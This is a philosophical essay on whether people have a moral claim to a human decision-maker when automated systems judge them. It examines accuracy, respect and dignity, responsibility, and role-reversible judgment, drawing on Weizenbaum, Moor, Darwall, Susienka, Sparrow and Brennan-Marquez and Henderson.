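# Whether People Are Owed a Human Judge: Moral Objections to Automated Decisions About Persons

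## What objection is left when the machine is as accurate as a person

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a mortgage, a welfare payment or bail. Most criticism of it concerns mistakes and discrimination. A smaller body of work, in philosophy and law, asks whether people can object to a machine's judgment of them even when the judgment is sound, and whether they have a right to have a person decide or review their case. Computer scientists and philosophers were already arguing about this in the 1970s. Huq (2020) explains in *A Right to a Human Decision* that EU data protection law now gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, but finds no general justification for such a right.

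Suppose a woman applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor and does not get it. In one version, three managers read her application, discuss it and turn her down. In the other, a statistical model scores her application below the company's cut-off, and the company rejects her before anyone has read it. The managers and the model have been equally accurate in the past, and she misses the same salary either way. The question is whether she has a complaint in the second version that she does not have in the first.

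In both versions she undergoes an evaluation, a judgment of how a person measures up to some standard of merit, risk or need. Both end in a consequential decision, one that seriously affects a person's prospects, liberty, health or income. Only the model's refusal is an automated decision, because a computer system determines the outcome and no person judges the case. She is the decision-subject, and the company, which chose to use the model, is the deploying organisation. Many real decisions fall between the two versions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after an AI system has assessed the customer's credit, and cites the worry that such employees may merely "rubber stamp" what the computer has prepared. The matched pair leaves out such arrangements so that no person's judgment of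 her enters the second refusal.

### Objections that depend on results, and objections that do not

An objection depends on results if it would no longer apply once the machine decided as well as a person does. The clearest example is the complaint that a hiring model rejects too many good candidates. Objections about bias usually depend on results too. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, notes that bias can be framed as a failure of accuracy. This framing fits COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The people it wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend were more often black, and the reoffenders it missed were more often white.

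COMPAS also shows why a fair comparison needs more than a single success rate. Two deciders can be right equally often while one concentrates its mistakes on a particular group, so the assumption of equal accuracy has to include that the model treats no group worse than the panel does. A decider might also reject the applicant because of her race and happen to be right about how she would have done in the job. That would wrong her whether the panel or the model did it, so it gives her no reason to prefer the panel.

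Opacity, the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its output, raises two objections, only one of which depends on accuracy. If nobody can inspect the scoring, mistakes go unnoticed, but this worry fades as evidence of a good record builds up. The applicant may also want a reason for her refusal that she can understand and answer, which a good record does not give her.

People who dislike automated decisions seldom separate concerns about accuracy from other objections. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), 777 participants evaluated four decision-making scenarios and significantly preferred a human decision in three of them. They valued human judgment, an understanding of context, and the ability to consider what numbers leave out. Each of these might matter because it leads to better decisions, or it might matter even if it doesn't.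 The participants also saw unfair or manipulated outcomes as failures of accuracy. Their preference doesn't show whether any objection remains when a machine is as accurate as a person, because some of them may have doubted that a machine ever is.

*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, raises an objection that does not depend on results. The paper argues that computers' decisions are different in nature from human ones, not that they will be morally worse. A computer that has never felt pain cannot grasp the full weight of the reasons against torture, even if it "knows" that torture is wrong, and giving more correct answers would not change that.

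### Equal totals and identical decisions

"Equally accurate" can mean getting the same number of cases right or getting the same cases right, and a panel and a model can do the first while disagreeing on many cases. Suppose each decides the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 800 right, so each makes 200 mistakes. A yes-or-no case has only one wrong answer, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If they have *k* mistakes in common, each makes 200 − *k* mistakes that the other doesn't, so they disagree on 2 × (200 − *k*), or 400 − 2*k*, cases.

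| Mistakes in common | Panel's mistakes alone | Model's mistakes alone | Cases on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 40 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 400 |

If the model's mistakes were unrelated to the panel's, we would expect them to have 40 in common, because the model would be wrong on a fifth of the 200 cases that the panel gets wrong. Two deciders with the same 80 percent accuracy could therefore easily give different answers in about a third of all cases. Higher accuracy limits this disagreement. If each were right in 950 cases out of 1,000, they could disagree on 100 at most.

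When the mistakes do not overlap at all, the model misjudges 200 people whom the panel would have judged correctly, and the panel would have misjudged 200 others. The company may be indifferent between these outcomes, but the people concerned will not be. The mistakes can also differ in kind. The panel's 200 might all be good candidates whom it refused, and the model's 200 all poor candidates whom it hired. The totals would match, but the panel's mistakes would harm the rejected candidates, while the model's would harm the company. Susienka describes a bank that designs its system to keep out risky borrowers rather than to be right as often as possible, and accepts that it will turn away some safe ones as well.

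For arguments about policy, it is enough that the machine and the person make the same number of mistakes, provided the mistakes are of comparable kinds. If they do, there is no reason to ban hiring models for producing more bad decisions. An applicant whose file nobody has looked at yet also has the same 80% chance of being judged correctly by either, as long as nobody knows which kinds of cases each tends to get wrong.

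An argument that the model wrongs a particular person, even if it decides her case correctly, needs more than that. If the panel would have hired her, she has an obvious complaint about the outcome, which will obscure any subtler complaint about who judged her. One has to hold her result fixed, which is why both the panel and the model refuse the applicant in the matched pair. To make the same argument about a whole practice, one has to hold every result fixed, as Susienka does by imagining an AI system that consistently reaches the same conclusions as human experts.

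A person and a model can reach the same decision on different grounds. Managers might reject a job applicant because she has never run a team, while a model might reject her because people from her postcode tend to resign early. Since the decision is the same, an objection to the model has to be about something else, perhaps the grounds for the decision or the fact that no person considered them.

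### Losing something, being wronged and having a right

If an objection of this kind succeeds, the most modest conclusion it could support is that something of value is lost when no person judges the applicant. This can be true even if nobody has wronged her. When a village shopkeeper retires, for example, the customers lose their daily conversation over the counter, but the shopkeeper does not wrong them by retiring.

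If the company wrongs the applicant, she has a claim against it. A claim, or directed duty, is a duty owed to a particular person, so breaking it wrongs that person, beyond any harm it does to the world in general, and gives her standing to complain. If a man promises to feed his neighbour's cat and forgets, the neighbour can demand an apology, but a passer-by who disapproves cannot. If the applicant has a claim to a human judge, she can insist on one or waive it, and the company does not meet its duty to her by pointing out that other applicants like the model's speed.

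Philosophers call a reason pro tanto if it counts for something but other reasons can outweigh it, and a person's claim can be pro tanto too. The company might owe the applicant a human judge and still be justified in using the model because 40,000 people have applied and it has four managers. Her claim would still count, and the company may owe her something else instead, such as an explanation or a chance of review. Other pro tanto reasons do not depend on anyone being owed anything. For example, managers lose the skill of judging applicants if they stop practising it, which is a reason against using the model but does not give the applicant a claim.

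Whether the law should enforce a right to a human decision is a further question. Breaking a promise to a friend usually wrongs the friend, but courts stay out of it because proof is hard to get and enforcement would itself do damage. Someone who wants a legal right has to show that enforcing it would get the applicant what she can claim, and that the burden on other people would be reasonable.

Writers on the subject tend to move quickly from the claim that a person loses something to the claims that she is wronged and that she has a right to a human judge. Susienka makes all three in a single argument about respect, holding that in some cases a machine's decision would be an injustice even if experts agreed with it. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI stresses that a person can say a moral agent has wronged her. Taken strictly, this creates a difficulty for the applicant, because if the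 model is not a moral agent, it cannot wrong her. The wrongdoer has to be the organisation that chose to leave her case to a model, and any unmet duty has to be that organisation's.

### Weizenbaum and Moor

The idea that computers should not do some of the tasks they could perform goes back to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation, and he was alarmed that people confided in it. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, complained that people had let technology frame their questions, so that they asked "will it work?" instead of "is it good?". Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes his remark that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves no basis for challenging it.

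In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes arrive at correct ones. He argued that they still ought not to be given such tasks, because they would always decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The passage, which Berry reproduces in *Judging Computation* (2024), concludes that since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, nobody should now give them tasks that demand wisdom. This conclusion is a separate argument that depends on something computers lacked in 1976, and a wise computer would defeat it. The objection to the bases of a computer's decisions applies even when the decisions are correct, and the later objections that survive equal accuracy descend from it. The Stanford computer scientist Buchanan, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and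 Human Reason* (1976), took the book as a moral argument and thought that even readers who did not share its alarm could use it to "sharpen our moral criteria".

According to Weizenbaum, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, could see no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient loses. He set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but he feared that a machine's patients would learn to regard themselves as mere objects. This is a prediction about consequences that a count of correct decisions would not measure, and only evidence could confirm it. An applicant whose self-image is unharmed by a model's refusal would need some other ground for complaint.

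James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, took the opposite approach. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), he began by defending the idea that computers make decisions. In a narrow sense, making a decision is just selecting a course of action, which a coin toss can do. In a broad sense, it includes investigating and weighing the options. Moor thought Arthur Samuel's checkers program qualified even in the broad sense, because it looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and adjusted its scoring with experience. He therefore treated a computer's competence at a given kind of decision as an empirical matter, to be judged by its record and the justifications it can offer.

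Whether a decision maker's record or its reasons count for more depends on how clear the standards are. A bet on a horse race has clear standards, so a bettor who keeps winning needs no reasons. The standards for a professor's grades are fuzzy, so one has to look at why each student got the grade. Moor's example of a program that could explain its conclusions was MYCIN, which used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. The standards for hiring are fuzzier than a figure like 800 out of 1,000 suggests. Equal accuracy is harder to establish there than to assume for the sake of argument, because someone must first say what a right decision is, and a company rarely learns how the people it refused would have turned out.

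Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused being an outsider with being incompetent. A physician from outside a community may treat its sick better than any of its members could, and a computer that never has an infection may be very good at deciding about infections. It might even produce excellent legal or clinical justifications. This is a good answer to the charge that an alien intelligence must decide badly, but it does not answer someone who accepts that the decision was good and still wants a fellow human to have made it.

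Moor then rejects the rules that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make, can make more competently, or cannot override. If computer diagnosis saved many lives, that benefit would outweigh people's wish to decide for themselves. A less competent machine may be preferable where the work is dangerous or numbingly dull. And if accidents rose sharply whenever people overrode the computers driving their cars, there would be a case for removing the override. Moor thinks the decision to use a computer should depend on whether it serves human values better in that particular situation. His one exception is that computers should never choose the basic goals and values themselves.

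None of the rejected rules mentions the person the computer is judging. Moor could add "having a human judge" to the list of things that people value, but it would then be one more item to weigh against speed and cost. A claim would do more for the applicant, because it would entitle her to demand a justification from the company even if the weighing went against her. Moor does not argue that there are no such claims, but his method has no separate place for them.

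His exception has also been criticized. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that values are too intertwined with computer decision-making for anyone to keep the choice of values out of it. To rank applicants, for example, a hiring model has to weigh experience against promise, or the risk of a bad hire against the risk of losing a good one. Each trade-off is a value judgment, even if nobody at the company ever stated it.

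Moor ends by arguing that computers cause their decisions but are not morally or legally responsible for them. Humans therefore have a continuing duty to ask how a computer has shown its competence and why it is better to use a computer than a person in a given situation. He expected economic pressure to discourage them from asking. In the case of the refused applicant, that duty falls on the company, but Moor does not say whether the company owes her the answers.

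## Respect, dignity and bearing the weight of a decision

Moor left open whether the refused applicant has a claim to a human judge. The most direct argument for such a claim is that people are owed respect simply as persons, and that leaving a grave decision about someone to a machine denies her that respect even when the decision is right.

### Two kinds of respect

Philosophers who write about respect often rely on a distinction from Stephen Darwall's *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977). Darwall began with a puzzle, which Lingle quotes in *Rethinking Respect*: "how could respect be something which is due to all persons?" But we also think that people earn respect and can lose it, as a judge who takes bribes loses it. Darwall answered that the word "respect" covers two different attitudes.

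Appraisal respect is thinking well of someone, especially of her character. It comes in degrees, and some people deserve more of it than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) defines recognition respect as the disposition to give some fact about a thing its appropriate weight in deciding what to do, and to keep one's conduct within the limits that fact sets. One can have recognition respect for a law, a dangerous animal or a friend's feelings. When the relevant fact is that someone is a person, everyone has an equal claim to recognition respect, so a judge who despises a defendant must still hear him out.

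The dignity objection has to be about recognition respect. The company's refusal expresses a low opinion of the applicant as a warehouse supervisor, but the managers' opinion was just as low. If the low opinion were the insult, she would have the same complaint against them. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) similarly argues that dignity requires a decision which could do serious harm to rest on "respectful deliberation" about the person's own circumstances, but does not entitle anyone to a favourable decision.

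Under Darwall's definition, a decision maker respects people by giving their personhood its proper weight. The definition does not specify how much weight is proper or who must give it, so the claim that respect requires a human decision maker needs a further argument.

### The argument from moral weight

Susienka offers one, which has four steps:

1. When a decision affects a person's most basic interests, especially life and liberty, she can claim recognition respect in the making of it.
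2. This respect requires a moral agent who endorses the decision for this particular person, understands what it will mean for her life, and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. An AI system cannot bear the moral weight of a decision.
4. So if an AI system makes such a decision and no moral agent takes it up, the person does not get the respect she can claim, even if the decision is correct.

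Suppose a man is sentenced to nine years in prison for a crime. In one courtroom, a judge who has studied the case tells him she thinks nine years is right. In another, a clerk reads "nine years" off a screen, and every expert who later reviews the case agrees with the figure. On Susienka's view, the clerk has only reported an output, and nobody has judged that this man should lose nine years of his life. She adds that people who make such decisions should feel their burden, because determining the course of someone's life "ought not leave us cold".

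Her complaint differs from the better-known worry about a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. A responsibility gap typically arises when a learning system has done harm and it is unclear who should answer for it. Susienka's gap exists even when nothing has gone wrong, and it is clear who should have filled it. A government could close the responsibility gap in the second courtroom by making the justice minister liable for every faulty sentence. The man would then know whom to sue, but still nobody would have judged his case. In an essay on autonomous weapons, Defense One (2015) likewise suggested that naming a responsible party could solve the accountability problem, and that respect was harder to secure. It also asked whether respect is a real requirement or only a "romantic notion".

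Susienka concentrates on relationships that already carry duties, such as those between judge and defendant, doctor and patient, or fellow citizens. This makes it easier to explain who wrongs whom. A doctor has a duty of care to her patient before any software is involved, so if she lets the software alone decide to stop his treatment, she fails in that duty. The company in the warehouse case has had no dealings with the applicant and has no comparable duty to her, so the argument does not apply to her case without a further premise. Susienka does not intend the argument to cover every consequential decision, but expects it to apply mainly to those about liberty, health and relationships, and would leave the exact boundaries to public debate.

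An argument that relies on roles has a drawback, because societies can change them. Suppose a country abolishes its traffic judges and has a computer system decide all appeals against driving bans. No judge neglects a duty, since none remain. It is still more plausible that drivers have a complaint than that a government can extinguish people's claims by abolishing jobs. But their complaint must then rest on what the state owes to every person, and the judge's role was only a vivid example of that. Susienka can accept this, since she grounds recognition respect in being a human moral agent, but it makes her restriction to particular roles seem like a matter of emphasis.

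### Does respect require someone who feels the weight?

Few people would deny that those who decide about life and liberty should give proper weight to the fact that they are dealing with persons. One might ask why this applies only when the stakes are high, since people are always persons. The natural reply is that the stakes affect how much attention is appropriate. A ticket machine, for example, doesn't need to take account of anyone's circumstances. On this view there is no sharp threshold, which fits the idea of settling the boundaries by debate.

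The second premise, that respect requires a moral agent's endorsement, is easier to dispute, because respect is sometimes only a matter of conduct. Drivers respect a speed limit by staying under it, whatever they feel about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that where respect is a duty, the duty may require only a certain kind of behaviour. Lingle thinks recognition respect for persons is mostly a matter of conduct too. We usually respect other people's rights almost as a matter of course, by doing some things and refraining from others. Lingle argues that this behaviour derives from a richer attitude, an inclination to take up another person's perspective because one values it, but can occur without that attitude.

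Lingle is not writing about machines, but if the account is right, a court could treat a defendant with respect by telling him the charge, hearing his side, giving reasons and allowing an appeal, even if nobody there was moved by his fate. Institutions can also express respect or disrespect themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites laws against torture, which express respect for persons, and slavery, which is profoundly disrespectful of them.

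The same entry describes a teenager who disdains adults but is polite to a friend's parents because he wants to borrow their car. He behaves respectfully without respecting them, which suggests that the motive matters too. A court that granted hearings only because they were cheaper than lawsuits would resemble the teenager. But the right motive might belong to whoever set up the procedure. If a parliament gave defendants a hearing because it took them seriously as persons, the hearing could express that respect even if the clerk was not thinking about them.

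It is also unclear what bearing the weight of a decision requires. Susienka includes endorsing the decision, understanding it, taking responsibility for it and feeling its gravity. If the feeling is essential, a careful judge who stays calm through her fortieth sentencing of the month wrongs the defendant. But a supervisor can endorse a sentence by spending four seconds approving it on a screen, and Susienka would not accept that as bearing its weight. A more defensible requirement, between these two, is that a person attends to the facts of the case and could really decide otherwise. This requires no particular emotion and is close to a duty of consideration, the duty to attend to and weigh the facts about a person that bear on the decision.

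### What the argument assumes about AI

Susienka anticipates the objection that she has "rigged the argument" by presuming that AI systems are not agents. She grants that many of them are agents in a rudimentary sense, because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she denies that they can take moral responsibility, because they lack self-consciousness, emotion, a human kind of body and the shared vulnerability from which compassion can grow. These are reasons for the third premise, but whether they succeed depends on what it means to bear the weight of a decision.

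If bearing the weight of a decision means having certain experiences, such as dread at sending someone to prison, it is plausible that no current AI system can do it. But it is then harder to see why a defendant would be entitled to have someone undergo those experiences on his account. If it instead means attending to the facts, being able to reconsider, and answering for the decision, the defendant clearly has an interest in it. But the third premise, about AI, then depends on what machines can do, including whether they can judge for reasons at all. A definition that makes the premise about AI secure therefore weakens the premise about respect, and vice versa. The argument is not circular, but it is less secure than it looks on either reading.

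Susienka also argues that even if an AI system could bear the moral weight, it would lack "the relational obligations that we bear to one another". She might mean that an AI system could not have such obligations. But her argument supposes that the system can take moral responsibility, and it is unclear why such a system could not take on the duties of an office. Judges acquire their duties to defendants on appointment, just as a locum doctor acquires duties to the patients on a ward she has never visited before.

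The fallback position might instead be that these obligations are ours and that we cannot fulfil them by sending someone else. A man who promises to visit a friend in hospital, for example, does not keep his promise by sending a kind stranger. But judging is not usually personal in this way. Courts reassign cases when a judge falls ill, and the defendant cannot insist on the original judge. To object to an AI replacement, he would have to claim that any replacement must be human. That might be true, perhaps because a human judge shares his vulnerability, but it needs a separate defence, because the fallback position includes the concession that the AI system can show him respect.

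### Who shows the disrespect?

If a model cannot wrong an applicant, it cannot insult her either, so any disrespect must come from the people who use it. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who writes about military robots, examines this point for weapons that select their own targets in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He begins with Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him "as a subject". When a robot picks the target, it can seem that nobody has decided this person should die, and that the relationship Nagel requires is therefore missing.

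Sparrow then considers another description, on which the robot is a tool and the relationship holds between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. The officer does not know who those people will be, but neither does one who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away. On this description the relationship exists, but Sparrow thinks it is not a respectful one, because sending a robot to kill people treats them "like vermin". In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue that these robots do not differ in this way from weapons that armies already accept. They also suggest that using the robots can be consistent with respect if it harms fewer people.

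Describing the machine as a tool suits civilian decisions too. Suppose two hospital boards adopt software to allocate intensive-care beds. The first does so after testing the software on past cases, finding it as good as the doctors, and concluding that the doctors' time would be better spent on treatment. The second does so because its members are tired of facing angry families. Even if the software and its decisions are identical, the second board has shown the patients less respect. If this is right, using a machine is not disrespectful in itself, and whether it shows disrespect depends partly on why the organisation chose it and what it did to make sure the choice was a good one.

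Someone behind the system could perhaps bear the weight, but Susienka requires someone to endorse the judgment "for this person". Suppose an official designs the rules by which a system decides claims for disability benefit, tests and signs them, and answers in person for every mistake. She expects the system to refuse 6,000 of next year's 20,000 claimants, and she has thought hard about what a refusal will mean for them. She has not met Susienka's requirement, because she has not thought about any one claimant in particular.

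That requirement is too strict for some decisions. When a parliament sets the pension age at 67, it affects millions of people its members will never meet. A woman of 66 may think the age too high, but it is no insult to her that nobody considered her case individually before rejecting her application. Her date of birth settles the matter under the rule, and whoever endorsed the rule has endorsed the result. The official's responsibility is enough for claims of this kind. It is not enough when a claimant's illness comes and goes in a pattern that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, because neither the official nor anyone else has judged that claim.

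Susienka doubts that having a person approve each output would help much, because people under pressure to conform will rarely overrule a system. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a 2019 study for the Council of Europe, that such people may become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

### An exam, a lottery and a careless panel

Three cases give reason to doubt that respect requires a human evaluator. In the first, a trainee pharmacist sits a multiple-choice licensing exam. A scanner marks her answers, and no person looks at her work. She scores 58 against a pass mark of 60, so she cannot practise this year. She will be disappointed, but it would be odd for her to feel insulted.

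One explanation is that marking a multiple-choice paper only means comparing the answers with a key. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) makes a related distinction between complying with moral rules and making moral decisions, and people often think the latter takes a mind capable of ethical awareness and compassion. A defender of the moral-weight argument might add that the examiners bore the weight when they wrote the questions and chose the pass mark. That is reasonable, but the people who design other automated systems could then make the same defence.

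Suppose instead that the trainee fell ill halfway through the exam and asks the board to take this into account, but the board's system rejects her request because its form has no box for illness. She now has a complaint that she did not have about the scanner, because nobody has weighed her illness, which is relevant to the decision.

In the second case, a doctor has one dose of a drug and five patients who need it equally and would benefit equally. She draws lots, and the four who lose die. Lives are at stake and the doctor has a duty of care to each patient, so this is the sort of decision for which Susienka demands a human judgment. Yet drawing lots seems more respectful than giving the dose to the patient whose company the doctor most enjoys. The doctor takes responsibility for using a lottery, but she never judges that any particular patient should go without.

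A lottery would be an outrageous way to decide whether a defendant is guilty, because it would ignore the evidence. A lottery is respectful only when there are no relevant differences between the people involved. Defenders of the moral-weight argument could reply that a lottery does not evaluate anyone, whereas an automated bail decision does. That is a good reply, but it narrows the first premise from all high-stakes decisions to those that call for a judgment about the individual.

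In the third case, the three members of a parole board receive 90 files and spend two minutes on each. They glance at the first page, vote and sign. The members are moral agents, the prisoners know their names, and they endorse every decision, at least by signing it. But a prisoner whose file they barely opened has not received the respect he is owed. Susienka can agree, because she holds that recognition respect is missing whenever no one bears the weight of the decision. The board also fails the standard of respectful deliberation in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*.

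One could object that the panel is still better than a machine, because its members could have read the file and the prisoner can reproach them for not doing so, whereas it would be pointless to reproach a model. But if the prison service had used a model, he could reproach the service for much the same reason, that nobody considered his case. Answering these complaints requires a human evaluator only if a machine cannot consider a case, however thoroughly it processes the file.

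### The dignity of the people who decide

Susienka's second argument concerns the people who hand over their decisions. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey's idea that democracy depends on citizens' sense of "effective responsibility" for their society, and starts to break down when they feel their contribution does not matter. She also cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who wrote in 2020 that in a free society any statement of what the law requires is also a question about whether to follow it. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the man in front of her may come to doubt that the law is just, but if a computer imposes it, nobody is put in the position that might prompt that doubt. Susienka fears that people who stop making such judgments will lose the capacity to make them, and with it part of what makes a life worthy of human dignity.

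The idea that people can fail to respect their own dignity is old. Kant believed that a person can treat even herself merely as a means, for instance by lying, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* finds it hard to see how lying to someone else would do this. Susienka's account, which is based on lost capacities, is easier to follow. It is also a prediction, and its strength depends on how much people delegate. She accepts that the damage may be less acute in a single case but expects it to build up as delegation spreads. Sentencing guidelines already narrow what a judge can decide, but we would need evidence to tell whether they have dulled judges' moral sense.

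If the prediction is right, it is a reason to keep people making these decisions, but like the managers' loss of practice in hiring, it doesn't give the person being judged a claim to a human judge. A defendant who got a human judge mainly so that judges could stay in practice would be a means of training them. This wouldn't harm him if the judge were as accurate as the machine, but if the judge made more mistakes, the defendant would be risking his liberty for other people's moral development.

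### Treating people as mere means

That last worry is Kantian. Kant held that persons have dignity, a worth that does not depend on their usefulness to anyone, and that we must never treat them merely as means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this forbids treating someone as if her usefulness were her only value, but it still allows us to make use of people, as we do when we hire a plumber.

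Critics of automated decisions sometimes make this charge, but it does not fit the warehouse applicant well, because the company has not used her for anything. It would be using her if it secretly kept her application to train next year's model, but she could make that complaint even if the managers had read her application and rejected her themselves. A court uses a thief when it gives him a long sentence to frighten other thieves, and a human judge can do that as easily as a machine. These may be serious wrongs, but neither depends on who or what made the decision.

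A broader version of the charge is that automated decisions treat people as objects. This is closer to what many critics have in mind, but they still have to explain what treating someone as an object involves. The scanner processes the pharmacist's answer sheet like any other sheet of paper, but this does not mean that the examiners regard her as a thing.

The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* considers the related argument that if it is wrong to treat persons as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. But the second claim does not follow from the first. The slips of paper in the doctor's lottery are mere means, and the doctor treats her five patients as equals by letting the slips decide. The essay points out that the argument would also count against every use of autonomous systems. The essay holds that people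 maintain respect for those affected to the extent that they still make the decision themselves or act on the output of a decision-support system. The parole board example suggests that this is too generous, since people can act on an output without thinking about the case.

### Could the insult fade?

On another view, an automated decision is insulting because of what it expresses, which depends on social convention. Sparrow defends a version of this view for weapons. He observes that societies differ on what counts as mistreating a corpse, although the duty to treat even a dead enemy with respect is more fundamental than any particular custom. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and concludes that using them to kill would currently express disrespect. He admits that this makes the case against such weapons "(much) weaker" than their critics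 might like, but still thinks it strong enough to support a treaty, and notes that people once widely regarded chemical weapons as legitimate too. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes dignity itself depend on convention by defining it as the respect owed to an entity because of its "collectively enacted status" as a person.

Convention would explain why a machine-marked exam seems normal and a machine-made prison sentence does not. It also gives weight to people's reactions. Many participants in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) found something undignified or "weird" in decisions made by algorithms. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) argue in *The Technology of Outrage* that disputes about algorithmic bias can mask deeper concerns about personhood and dehumanisation. But if such reactions make automated decisions insulting, the decisions will stop being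 insulting once people get used to them. A company could wrong the applicant today by rejecting her application unread, yet not wrong her daughter by doing the same in thirty years. Companies could even cause this change themselves by automating so many decisions that nobody expected anything else.

That is hard to accept, because people can also get used to real insults. Many people once thought it natural that women could not serve on juries, but the exclusion was still disrespectful. People can also take offence where there is no disrespect, so their reactions are at best evidence that something is wrong. A general commitment to dignity does not resolve the question either, because people who share it can disagree about what it requires. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) call this normative ambiguity in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated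 Decision-Making*, and use human dignity as one of their examples.

Convention probably settles some of the ways we show respect, such as whether a judge delivers a sentence in person or by letter. One way to test whether a complaint rests on more than convention is to try stating it without mentioning how anyone feels. The prisoner can say that the parole board did not read his file. The pharmacist has a complaint of this kind only if the exam ignored something about her that it should have taken into account. The man given a nine-year sentence by an automated system can say that no person judged he deserved it. But if the system weighed everything a good judge would have weighed, he still has to explain why a person should have done the weighing.

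## Being judged by someone who could stand in your place

The convicted man might answer that a person should have weighed his case because a person could have been in his position. A judge who sentences someone for dangerous driving also drives, and might one day carelessly hit a cyclist and be charged, but the sentencing system can never be a defendant.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, turn this thought into an argument about democracy. They note that people often defend human judgment for its results, on the grounds that experienced humans catch errors of interpretation, some disastrous, that machines miss. They expect this defence to "wear thin" as technology improves, so they ask why people should still judge if machines no longer made such errors.

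Their answer is role-reversibility, the condition that the one who judges could be in the place of the one judged, and the reverse. The argument has four steps:

1. In a democracy, citizens are collectively responsible for judging one another under laws that they impose on themselves.
2. A judgment is part of this self-rule only if the judge and the person judged could have changed places.
3. A machine cannot change places with a defendant, because it has no liberty or livelihood to lose.
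4. So a person judged by a machine misses something that democratic equality requires, even if the verdict is correct.

In a 2019 review for the online law journal Jotwell, Frank Pasquale quotes Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's article on how a judge and a defendant should be able to see a verdict. The judge can think that we have imposed these constraints on ourselves, and that someone else happens to be subject to them today. The defendant can think that we carry out this process ourselves, and that someone else happens to be doing it today. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also expect judges to take their task more seriously if they could be judged themselves, in the spirit of "there but for the grace of God". But they hold that role-reversibility would have value even if it didn't make judgments more accurate.

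### The monarch and the jury

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson separate this value from good results by comparing the machine to a monarch who applies the same rules as a democracy. Every subject gets the verdict that a democratic court would have given, yet the subjects do not govern themselves. The comparison is a convincing example of how people can object to who decides even when the decisions are faultless.

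It is less clear that they are objecting to the monarch's lack of exposure. Unlike a democratic judge, he is not subject to the law and nobody can remove him. A king who was subject to the law but could never lose his throne would still not be a democratic ruler. If a parliament gave an elected president lifelong immunity from prosecution, citizens might think it a bad idea, but they would not become a monarch's subjects. The main problem with the monarch seems to be that the public cannot control him. A sentencing machine need not have this problem, because a parliament can adopt it, rewrite its rules and switch it off.

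*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that AI cannot take part in the exchange between a community and its law that makes legal decisions legitimate, and proposes that the public should help write the principles an AI system follows. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, go further and argue that automation can promote equality. They draw on theories that define a free and equal society by the absence of human domination and hierarchy, and conclude that citizens have reason to welcome systems that replace officials' discretion. On this view, a monarch's subjects suffer because they depend on one man's will, whereas a machine that applies published rules has no will. But the people who write the rules do, so citizens may now depend on them instead.

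The jury suits role-reversibility better than the monarch does. Jurors judge a single case and then go back to living under the same law, so a juror and a defendant could swap roles in another case. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping it, though they do not claim it is why juries came into being. They argue that even when a jury reaches the same verdict as a judge would have, ordinary people have had to recognise what judgment does to a human being.

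Professional judges fit the model less well, because they need years of training and an appointment, and most defendants never had a realistic prospect of either. If juries exemplify role-reversibility, much less of it is lost when a machine replaces a professional judge than when it replaces a jury.

### Machines as defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat role-reversibility as a value that other considerations can outweigh, and they do not settle which decisions need it. Someone could accept their whole argument and still let a machine handle parking fines. The argument also does not favour humans as such, since they think the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it "incorporates robo-defendants".

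A parliament could easily make a machine a defendant on paper, for example by allowing courts to fine a sentencing system for theft, but this would do nothing for the people it sentences. Pasquale points out that a robot might look remorseful on its way to jail without feeling remorse. He also cites a warning by Joanna Bryson and two co-authors that companies could use legally responsible robots as "liability shields". The roles would be reversible in a way that matters only if a penalty were bad for the machine itself, and legislation cannot bring that about. The reversibility condition is therefore about vulnerability, which raises the question of how much of it human judges share with the people before them.

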